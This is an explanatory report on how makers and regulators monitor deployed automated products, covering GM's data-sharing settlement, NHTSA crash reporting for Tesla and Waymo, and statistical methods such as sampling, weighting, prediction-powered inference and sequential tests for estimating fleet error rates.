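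General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar sold data on where and how people drove to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the companies had collected drivers' precise locations, in some cases every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and speeding. It also alleged that GM had used a misleading sign-up process and hadn't obtained proper consent. In 2024, before the FTC made these allegations, GM ended the driving-score programme that had produced much of the data.

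The FTC proposed a settlement with GM in January 2025 and made the order final a year later. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. It must also let drivers see and delete their data.

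A strict limit on collection would have reduced the harm in all three cases, because nobody can leak or sell a recording that never left the device. Access controls would also have helped. Tesla's reviewers could have used the footage they needed to train the driving software without having a way to share it with colleagues for fun.

### How US law differs

The GM order resembles European law in some respects, but it binds only one company. The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR or Article 5(3). The FTC mostly acts against unfair or deceptive practices, so a robot maker that clearly disclosed its uploads and protected the clips would run little risk of an FTC case. Children's data are an exception, because online services aimed at children under 13, which can include the services behind a connected toy, need a parent's consent to collect their data.

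Some states go further. California requires companies to collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and lets people opt out of the sale of their data. Since April 2026, Maryland has required companies covered by its privacy law to collect only what they reasonably need for a product or service the customer requested. In Maryland, the robot's maker would face almost the same argument as in Europe about whether checking errors across the fleet is part of what the customer asked for.

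## What does the monitoring of automated cars catch and miss?

Telemetry from automated cars is good at revealing serious crashes and the patterns behind them. It misses many minor crashes, some of the worst ones, and dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. A company that owns and runs its robotaxis can detect much of what the telemetry misses, but a maker whose customers own the cars can't.

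Cars are a good test of how much telemetry can catch. They are expensive, often connected and closely regulated, and a crash is a much clearer sign of failure than a wrong label on a video clip.

### Which crashes American companies must report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered companies to report certain crashes of cars with automation. This Standing General Order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

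The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. A crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash, and the crash had one of the consequences below.

| Consequence | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
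|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | No report | Same deadline, but only if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

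The 30-second rule can make a crash reportable even if the system was off at the moment of impact. For example, it applies if a driver sees the system steering towards a barrier, grabs the wheel, and hits the barrier three seconds later. The rule also covers crashes unrelated to the automation, such as when a driver switches the system off on a motorway exit and another car hits hers from behind at a traffic light 20 seconds later.

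The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from the car, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper. The company must report the crash even if it hasn't verified the information. But a company that never hears of a crash doesn't break the rule by failing to report it.

The 2025 amendment reduced the order's reporting requirements. Until then, companies had to report driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, some crashes had to be reported within one day, and a monthly report was due even if nothing had happened. If a car on Autopilot slides into a ditch and needs a tow truck, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, its maker no longer has to report the crash. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports criticised this change and argued that the regulator should have strengthened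 the programme instead.

NHTSA left the order unchanged in 2026 and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency rejected requests to make companies report their mileage and near-misses and have their reports independently checked, mainly because of the extra work. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates. The agency describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects, not a way to compare companies. It expects about 3,700 driver-assistance crash reports and 5,400 automated-driving crash reports a year, each taking a company about two hours to prepare.

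A month later the agency withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The crash reports therefore remain its main routine source of information on these systems.

### Why the counts can't rank the makers

Suppose two makers each have a million cars on the road, and each fleet has 1,000 reportable crashes a year. One maker's cars send a message when an airbag fires, so it learns of 900 crashes. The other relies on customer complaints and learns of 200. In the public figures, the first maker looks four and a half times as dangerous as the second.

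NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the crash data, warns that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Driver-assistance cars mostly belong to private owners, and the maker may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA therefore cautions against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

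The reports also lack the data needed to calculate rates, because companies don't have to disclose how many cars they have sold or how far the cars have driven.

Crash reports that start from telemetry can leave out the most important information, how badly people were hurt, because telemetry can show that an airbag fired but usually not whether the driver was injured. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covered the first 392 reported driver-assistance crashes, which companies had learned of mainly through telemetry and complaints or claims. Only 98 of the reports gave the severity of the injuries.

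Tesla has long disliked the order. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relayed a Reuters report from late 2024 that Tesla thought the data could mislead consumers, and that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more real-time crash data. Tesla is right that raw crash counts are a poor way to compare companies. But the way to account for how much each company's cars are driven is to publish mileage in a form that others could check, not to repeal the order.

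### What 956 crashes revealed about Autopilot

NHTSA's largest investigation of driver assistance shows how useful good records can be. It began after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles, and grew to cover 2,031,220 cars. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 of them and bases its conclusions on the other 467.

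A table in NHTSA's supplementary report, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), shows that the 489 crashes did not all lack usable data.

| How NHTSA classed the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering assistance, apparently by accident | 111 |
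| Set aside: another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| Set aside: too little data to decide | 131 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 |
| Set aside: the car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system | 75 |
| Set aside: other | 37 |

Data are missing for 131 crashes, or 14% of the total. That is fairly good for crashes spread over more than five years, but the figure excludes crashes that were never reported to the agency.

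For 446 of the crashes, investigators worked from on-board video, crash recorders and data logs. For the later 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. In 109 of the frontal crashes, the records were good enough to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for more than ten. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

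NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot to improve the warnings, and the agency then opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

The 956 crashes involved fewer than one in 2,000 of the cars under investigation. NHTSA found a fault in the design without following the cars that hadn't crashed, because every car had the same weakness. But it couldn't get a reliable crash rate from these records.

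### Crashes that Tesla never heard about

Most of Tesla's competitors told NHTSA that they rely mainly on customers' claims. Tesla's telemetry is better than that of most competitors, but it still has large gaps. A crashed Tesla can notify the company only if it has a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, has fired.

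According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. This suggests that Tesla gets no automatic message about most crashes serious enough for a police report, although the figure covers all makes of car and leaves out the other devices, so it doesn't measure how many crashes Tesla detects. If a Tesla on Autopilot knocks down a cyclist at low speed and he goes to hospital with a broken wrist, the crash is reportable, but Tesla might first learn of it from the cyclist's lawyer.

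Telemetry misses some serious crashes as well as minor ones, because a severe collision can tear off the antenna that sends the data. NHTSA learned from other sources, including complaints and media reports, of crashes with Autopilot engaged for which Tesla had received no telemetry notification.

A maker can also miss a crash that is in its data. When investigators asked about Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust, Tesla described "data and labeling limitations" that had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

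Crash reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The order in force had generally required reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Many of the late reports arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had since fixed, as Claims Journal (2025) also reported.

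NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), an October letter to Tesla, lists about 120 late crash reports and asks about server outages, interruptions in telemetry, and faulty communication modules in the cars. It also mentions "older data" that Tesla had begun to search after realising that some of its sources weren't flagging crashes as intended. Tesla had learned of some of the crashes through a data privacy request and a remark by an employee.

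An earlier version of the letter, sent in September, went further on complaints. NHTSA had received allegations that Tesla hadn't reported some crashes that customers had told the company about, and it demanded a list of all such cases. In the October letter, NHTSA instead asks how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry doesn't confirm. This matters because a company that trusts its telemetry over its customers will dismiss crashes that the telemetry missed.

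The audit was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). In July, Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* still described Tesla as under investigation for its reporting. Tesla's account of the cause therefore remains unconfirmed.

If Tesla's account is right, its monitoring failed silently because a car with a broken module looked like a car that hadn't crashed. A maker can tell the two apart by having every car send a short signal at regular intervals and checking which signals have stopped, though a car parked for a month in an underground garage would also look broken.

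### Rising counts and redacted reports in 2026

Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly figure so far, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) on the news site Electrek. The figure was 135 in March, 207 in May and 209 in June. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people.

A 75% increase in four months could come from more cars, more miles per car, better detection or worse driving by the system. If the miles driven with the system had doubled between March and July, the crash rate would have fallen. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, puts Tesla's share of all driver-assistance reports at about 85%, nearly 4,000 crashes, but accepts that Tesla probably also has the most miles.

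Outsiders can't always investigate individual crashes either. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has redacted the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota have redacted almost none. Without these fields, a reader can't tell whether a car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, or whether a software update made things worse.

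Electrek has tried to get around this by matching reports to local news, using the city, month, vehicle model, speed and time of the crash, which the public files still give. Electrek's Lambert matched one July report, of a left turn at 20 miles an hour, to a crash in Upper Marlboro, Maryland. State police said that a Tesla turning left had failed to yield to a motorcycle and that three people had died. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more matches.

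Such matches can establish that the system was engaged within the reporting window, but not that it caused the crash. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The written account should explain why a car stopped on a motorway, but Tesla had redacted it.

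NHTSA receives the full text, so it can still investigate, but the redactions prevent researchers, journalists and other makers from spotting a pattern the agency has overlooked. The agency's chief counsel can reject a claim of confidentiality, and NHTSA said in May that it would keep reviewing what it could release.

### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla publishes crash rates, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device fired. According to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Tesla's finance chief also claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes".

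The senators, who drew largely on a Reuters investigation, object to how Tesla made the comparison:

- Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployments, but counted other drivers' crashes by whether a vehicle was towed away, which happens in many milder collisions. Suppose that for every crash with an airbag deployment there are two that end with a tow truck. A system exactly as safe as the average driver would then look twice as safe.
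- It compared Teslas with all cars on US roads, which are much older on average and lack many safety features that new cars of any make have.
- It attributed a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system had been on within five seconds of the impact, compared with 30 seconds under NHTSA's order. If the driver takes over from a failing system and crashes eight seconds later, the crash drops out of Tesla's figure.
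- It relied on automatic telemetry, and Tesla's own safety report acknowledges that poor connectivity or damage can prevent the car from sending data.

All four choices tend to make Full Self-Driving look safer, but the true figure could still favour Tesla. Calculating it would require mileage by road type, crashes counted the same way for Full Self-Driving and human drivers, and a comparison with other new cars. Tesla presumably has most of the data on its own cars, but nobody outside the company can check it.

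### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo owns and operates its robotaxis, so it knows how far each car has driven and can examine the sensor records after any impact, however small. NHTSA expects companies to update 9% of their urgent reports on driver assistance with new information, but only 4% of those on automated driving, because automated cars tend to record crashes in detail from the start.

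Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Its researchers had explained the method in a 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported under NHTSA's order by the miles driven. For the human rate, they used police records and traffic estimates from the same areas, and gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most.

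They also had to correct for crashes that the police never hear about. Waymo reports even small collisions, while people often settle theirs privately. The researchers used a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half. If the 2026 analysis makes the same correction, removing it would still leave Waymo with about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

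One objection is that Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the average human drives an older car. The senators made the same complaint about Tesla. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) addressed this objection with insurance claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. The study came from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, so it wasn't fully independent, but the claims data don't depend on Waymo's own judgement of what counts as an injury.

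Critics also point out that companies choose their own method and no authority verifies the result. The senators make this point about the whole industry, citing a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a low injury rate doesn't establish how often robotaxis kill people.

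Koopman's objection still partly holds at 270 million miles. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, with a 17% chance of one or none. Waymo drives mostly in cities, where speeds are lower, so the right death rate to compare it with may be lower too. Its data are strong evidence of fewer injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

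### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash statistics miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service in 2026 after cars had driven through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. In November, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, so this episode would not add to the injury count.

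Waymo had sensor records of every encounter with a school bus, but in Austin the school district documented the violations, with cameras mounted on its buses. When a car's software wrongly classifies passing a bus as permitted, the car logs a normal overtaking manoeuvre, so no trigger flags the record.

The senators want companies to report traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency services as well as crashes. NHTSA declined to add near-misses, citing the burden. Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so they would show a change for the worse sooner. But companies would need a shared definition of a near-miss, or the company with the most sensitive definition would look the worst. NHTSA is instead developing standards for how automated cars must behave, with tests to measure it. The tests could cover school buses and construction zones, but only if somebody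 thinks to include them.

### Why this doesn't carry over to products people own

Waymo can monitor its cars in ways Tesla can't, largely because it keeps them instead of selling them to customers. Its cars return to its own depots, where they can upload large files without a mobile network and mechanics can replace broken modules. If a car stops sending data, Waymo can take it off the road until it is fixed. A robotaxi operator also learns of a crash because it has to recover the car and look after the passengers.

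A private owner may drive for weeks without a connection, sell the car, or have it repaired by a local garage that doesn't report the work. Tesla can't respond to failed antennas by locking two million people out of their cars. In Europe, it would also need the owner's consent for much of the data.

A robotaxi earns fares all day, which its operator can use to pay for close monitoring, but the maker of a private car or a home camera is usually paid once, so every year of monitoring reduces its profit. Waymo also has only thousands of cars, so its engineers can examine every collision.

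A company that rents cleaning robots to warehouses and services them itself could monitor its fleet much as Waymo does. If the same robots were used in private kitchens, their maker could monitor them at best as well as Tesla monitors its cars, because the robots have no airbags to trigger a message and police don't write a report when a robot hurts a pet.

### Recorders in the car

A crash recorder stores its data in the vehicle, so it works without a connection. It continuously keeps the last few seconds of data, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use, and saves the data when the car detects a strong enough impact. An investigator later downloads the data through a cable. The European Union has required these recorders in all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't require them but sets minimum standards for cars that have them.

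Recorders have traditionally saved the five seconds before impact, which is too short for many automation crashes. In more than half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, so the recording would begin after the driver should already have reacted. A five-second record also can't show whether the system was on 25 seconds before the crash, which the reporting order requires knowing. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule to extend the recording to 20 seconds.

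United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, requires a device that records when the system was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The device stores times and events rather than video. These records are often enough to establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they do not explain why the system failed to detect a lorry, for example.

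Neither device monitors a fleet. European law requires crash recorders to keep their data anonymous and lets authorities use the data only for accident research and analysis. Nobody reads out the recorders of cars that haven't crashed, so the data can't show how much the fleet drives or how often its cars crash. The recorders are useful for explaining crashes already found by other means.

### In-service reporting in Europe

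European and UN rules place more of the monitoring on the maker, as a condition of selling the car. Under UN Regulation No. 157, makers must have a process for tracking safety-relevant incidents caused by the system while it is engaged, fix any safety gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. Regulation No. 171 sets monitoring and reporting duties for driver-assistance systems.

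The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, require makers to report crashes and other safety-relevant occurrences, such as a vehicle driving outside the conditions it was designed for or failing to reach a safe stop when it needed to. As written, the rules cover some of the behaviour that the American order leaves out. But a maker can report only what it has noticed, and a car that misreads a school bus may not log an occurrence in Europe either.

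The European system is also much less open to the public. NHTSA publishes its reports every month, with redactions, and Electrek could do its matching only because of this. In Europe, makers report to the authorities, and Popa notes that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed. European authorities may therefore know more than American ones about how an automated car performs, while researchers and owners in Europe know less.

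## How much can a sample show about the whole fleet?

A fairly small random sample can show how often a fleet makes common errors, which neither crash reports nor triggered uploads can do on their own. Checking about 9,500 interactions is enough to measure a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points in a fleet of almost any size. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how the sample is drawn, and it can be badly wrong if some owners refuse to take part. Samples are also a poor way to measure rare harms.

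### How many clips to check

Suppose the maker of a home camera wants to know what share of the camera's labels are wrong, and has reviewers check n clips drawn at random. If the true error rate is p, the rate in the sample varies by chance, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Writing z for 1.96 and e for the margin the maker will accept, and solving for n, gives

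n = z²p(1−p)/e²

For an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, the required sample is 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 clips. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet. The maker can correct for size by dividing the result, n, by 1 + n/N, where N is the number of clips it draws from. In a fleet that produces 20 million clips a day, this reduces the sample by about five clips. In a fleet that produces 100,000 a day, a sample of 8,700 would be enough.

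The maker has to guess p in advance. If it plans for 1% and the true rate is 3%, its 9,500 clips give a margin of 0.34 points instead of 0.2, which is still good enough for most decisions.

Each camera can select clips for the sample at random. If every clip has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being kept, a million cameras that each record 20 clips a day will supply about 10,000 clips a day. A camera on a busy street that records 400 clips a day will contribute, on average, 80 times as many as one that records five. This weighting is correct for estimating the error rate per clip, but a maker that wants to know how the average household fares has to give every household the same weight.

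### Sampling cameras instead of clips

Collecting many clips from each household is often easier than recruiting more households, but clips from one camera resemble each other. If a spider has built a web across the lens, the tenth wrong label adds little to what the first nine showed.

Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if clips from the same camera are no more alike than clips from different cameras and 1 if all the clips from a camera turn out the same way. With m clips per camera, the maker must multiply its sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ. With 50 clips per camera and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the maker needs about 56,000 clips.

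| Clips from each camera | Design effect | Clips to check | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 13,300 | 2,700 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 56,000 | 1,120 |
| 500 | 50.9 | 484,000 | 970 |

With this correlation, the maker needs at least about 950 cameras to get a margin of 0.2 points, however many clips it checks. The best plan depends on prices. If enrolling a household costs $20 and checking a clip costs 50 cents, the cheapest option is to check about 19 clips from each of 1,400 cameras, for a total of roughly $41,000.

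A maker that ignores the correlation between clips from the same camera will be too sure of its result. If it takes 9,500 clips from 190 cameras and uses the simple formula, it will report a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points when the real one is about 0.5.

### Strata and panels

Suppose 2% of the cameras have a new image sensor. A random sample of 9,500 clips would include only about 190 from these cameras, too few to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one. The maker can instead divide the fleet into strata, such as regions, hardware versions or types of user, and sample each separately. It might check 4,000 clips from cameras with the new sensor and 8,000 from the rest.

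The maker then has to weight each stratum by its real share. If the new version gets 6% wrong and the others 0.9%, the fleet's error rate is 0.02 × 6% + 0.98 × 0.9%, or about 1%. Pooling the 12,000 clips without weighting would give 2.6%.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of add-on "skills" for AI agents, shows how much oversampling one group can distort an estimate. Skills with program scripts made up 11.5% of the 31,132 in the collection but 40% of the sample, because the researchers wanted enough of them to study. In the raw sample, 38.7% of skills had a vulnerability. Weighting the sample to match the collection reduced this to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan found in the whole collection.

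A fixed panel of consenting users is best for measuring change. The maker checks the same cameras before and after a software update, so lasting differences between homes cancel out. If cameras' error rates in the months before and after the update have a correlation of 0.8, a panel needs only a fifth as many cameras each month as fresh samples would to measure the change equally well.

A panel becomes less representative of the fleet as it ages. People who bought the camera last week aren't in a panel recruited two years ago, and members whose cameras work badly may drop out. Replacing a tenth of the panel every month would help, but it would reduce precision somewhat. Members may also behave differently because they know they are being checked. For instance, they may clean the lens more often.

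### Weighting the flagged clips

A maker can combine triggered uploads with random clips by checking every flagged clip and a random one in 1,000 of the rest. It then weights each error by the inverse of the clip's chance of selection. An error in a flagged clip counts once, and an error in an unflagged clip counts 1,000 times because it stands for about 1,000 errors among the unflagged clips, most of which nobody checked.

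| | Clips in a day | Checked | Errors found | Each counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 19,980,000 | 19,980 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 20,000,000 | 39,980 | 8,100 | | 108,000 |

In this example, the error rate is 0.54%, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. Dividing the errors found by the clips checked would give 20%. Counting only the flagged errors would miss 93% of all errors.

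Pinterest uses this method for a system that decides which posts need a human check for low quality. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people review the posts that the model flags and a random selection of those it lets through. The company records each post's chance of selection and uses it to estimate how many bad posts the model misses. Among the borderline posts it handles, the model lets 42% through without review and misses an estimated 13% of the bad ones, a figure Pinterest could not have estimated without the random checks.

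*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that the estimate has a large variance when a few failures carry most of the weight. If the camera's maker checked only one in 100,000 unflagged clips, it would find one error a day on average, and each would count as 100,000. On 37% of days it would find none and conclude that the fleet had made only 8,000 errors. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it somewhat.

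### An AI reviewer corrected by people

An AI reviewer can check far more clips than people can, but it makes mistakes of its own. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to correct them with a small set of human labels. The maker has the AI check a large random sample and has people check a small one that the AI checks as well. Then

estimated error rate = AI's rate in the large sample − (AI's rate − people's rate in the small sample)

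Suppose the AI reviewer finds errors in 1.15% of a million clips. People check another 2,000 clips and find that the AI flagged three correct labels as wrong and missed one error. The AI therefore overcounted by two errors in 2,000, or 0.1 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1.05%.

According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the variance of this estimate has two parts. One comes from the large sample and is almost zero with a million clips. The other is the variance of the difference between the AI's verdict and the human one, divided by the number of human checks. When errors are rare, the variance of that difference is roughly the share of clips on which the two disagree. In the example they disagree on 0.2% of clips, so the margin is about 0.2 points. Without the AI, the maker would need about 10,000 human checks for the same margin.

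Using an AI reviewer does not reduce the number of human checks needed if it disagrees with the human reviewers as often as the camera makes errors. For example, if the camera makes errors in 1% of clips, the maker would need as many human checks with an AI reviewer that is 99% accurate as without one. The method therefore helps most when camera errors are fairly common or the AI reviewer is very accurate.

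With a reviewer worse than that, the original method can give wider margins than the human labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. *PPI++* fixes this by using the data to set how much weight the AI's verdicts get, so a poor reviewer reduces precision only slightly. It still requires fresh labels, because the margins come out too narrow if the same cases are used both to train the reviewer and to correct it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. A maker that has used its 2,000 human-checked clips to improve the reviewer needs 2,000 new ones.

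Researchers who treat AI labels as correct when planning a study end up with samples that are too small, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which gives formulas for the number of human labels needed.

The maker can also choose which clips people check. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for medical AI that sends cases to people more often when the models are less certain, and weights the answers to account for this. It also chooses which of several models to use for each case, since a cheap one is often good enough. On three healthcare tasks, such as estimating how many AI-written hospital summaries match the patient's records, its margins of error were 10% to 40% narrower than those of single-model methods when budgets were tight. With a plain random sample, narrowing the margin by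 10% would take 23% more labels, and narrowing it by 40% would take nearly three times as many.

If the models are confidently wrong about one group of patients, the method will rarely send those patients' cases to a doctor. Brawand and colleagues warn that this can hide a decline in performance for that group, and recommend checking the uncertainty estimates for each group first.

### Checking again every week

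Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a maker samples its fleet every week and raises an alarm whenever a healthy fleet would produce such an extreme result at most 5% of the time. Over a year, a healthy fleet would then have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined.

A simple test for a rise in the error rate dates from the 1940s. Suppose the normal error rate is 1% and the maker wants to know if it has doubled. The maker starts with a score of 1. Each wrong label multiplies the score by 2, because a wrong label is twice as likely at an error rate of 2%. Each correct label multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The maker raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the error rate is still 1%, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most one in 20, even if the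 maker checks the score after every clip. If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after roughly 850 clips on average.

This test is slow when the trouble starts late. After 10,000 clips from a healthy fleet, the score has typically shrunk to less than a trillionth, and a doubling then takes nearly 9,000 clips to detect. The maker can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this makes a false alarm certain eventually, and the maker can only choose how rare false alarms are.

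*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a sequential test with an AI reviewer. Its method, like that of Schirmer and colleagues, raises an alarm when a cautious lower bound on the average error rate so far exceeds the original rate by more than a set margin. Because the measurement of the original rate is subject to chance, the method uses an upper bound on that rate, and a tight bound needs many labels. With 10,000 labelled clips and 95% confidence, a standard formula called Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper bound 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, a gap larger than the camera's whole error rate. Zhang and colleagues use a more refined method for this step.

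In one of their experiments, a language model answered questions that became harder from step 200 onwards. People labelled one answer per step and another model labelled 15. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, or about 450 with the strongest labelling model, compared with 530 for a test that used only the human labels. In an experiment on images that became gradually noisier, the combined method took about 160 steps to raise the alarm and human labels alone took 200, while the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm in the period.

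These gains are modest, but false alarms in the question-answering test stayed below the limit the team set. Their default limit is a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is tolerable for a maker that runs one monitor for the whole fleet.

### Samples of medical AI in use

Few makers of medical AI seem to sample this carefully. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call current monitoring manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review that found plans for surveillance after sale for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (62 of 692). The review counted only plans mentioned in public approval documents, so some makers may have plans that the documents leave out.

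Hospitals do somewhat better. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of them didn't check continuously for drift.

Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to consist of formal tests with known error rates. For a hospital scanner, the first test would check whether the patients or their images have changed since approval. If they have, a second would check whether accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed amount, such as two percentage points. If it has, the maker would look for the patients most affected. Setting this limit in advance prevents the maker from later deciding that a three-point drop was acceptable.

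The proposal's second test still needs correct answers, and Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of them as an open problem. Their tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, but scans from one hospital share a machine, staff and a local population. A maker that ignored the design effect would therefore get more false alarms than it planned for.

Aravind Eye Hospitals in India used an AI system from Google and Verily to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. To check the system, the companies drew about 400 images at random from all its users roughly every quarter and had three eye specialists grade each one. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,537 of these images, from 45 Aravind sites between 2019 and 2023. More than 600,000 patients had been screened by the time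 of the study.

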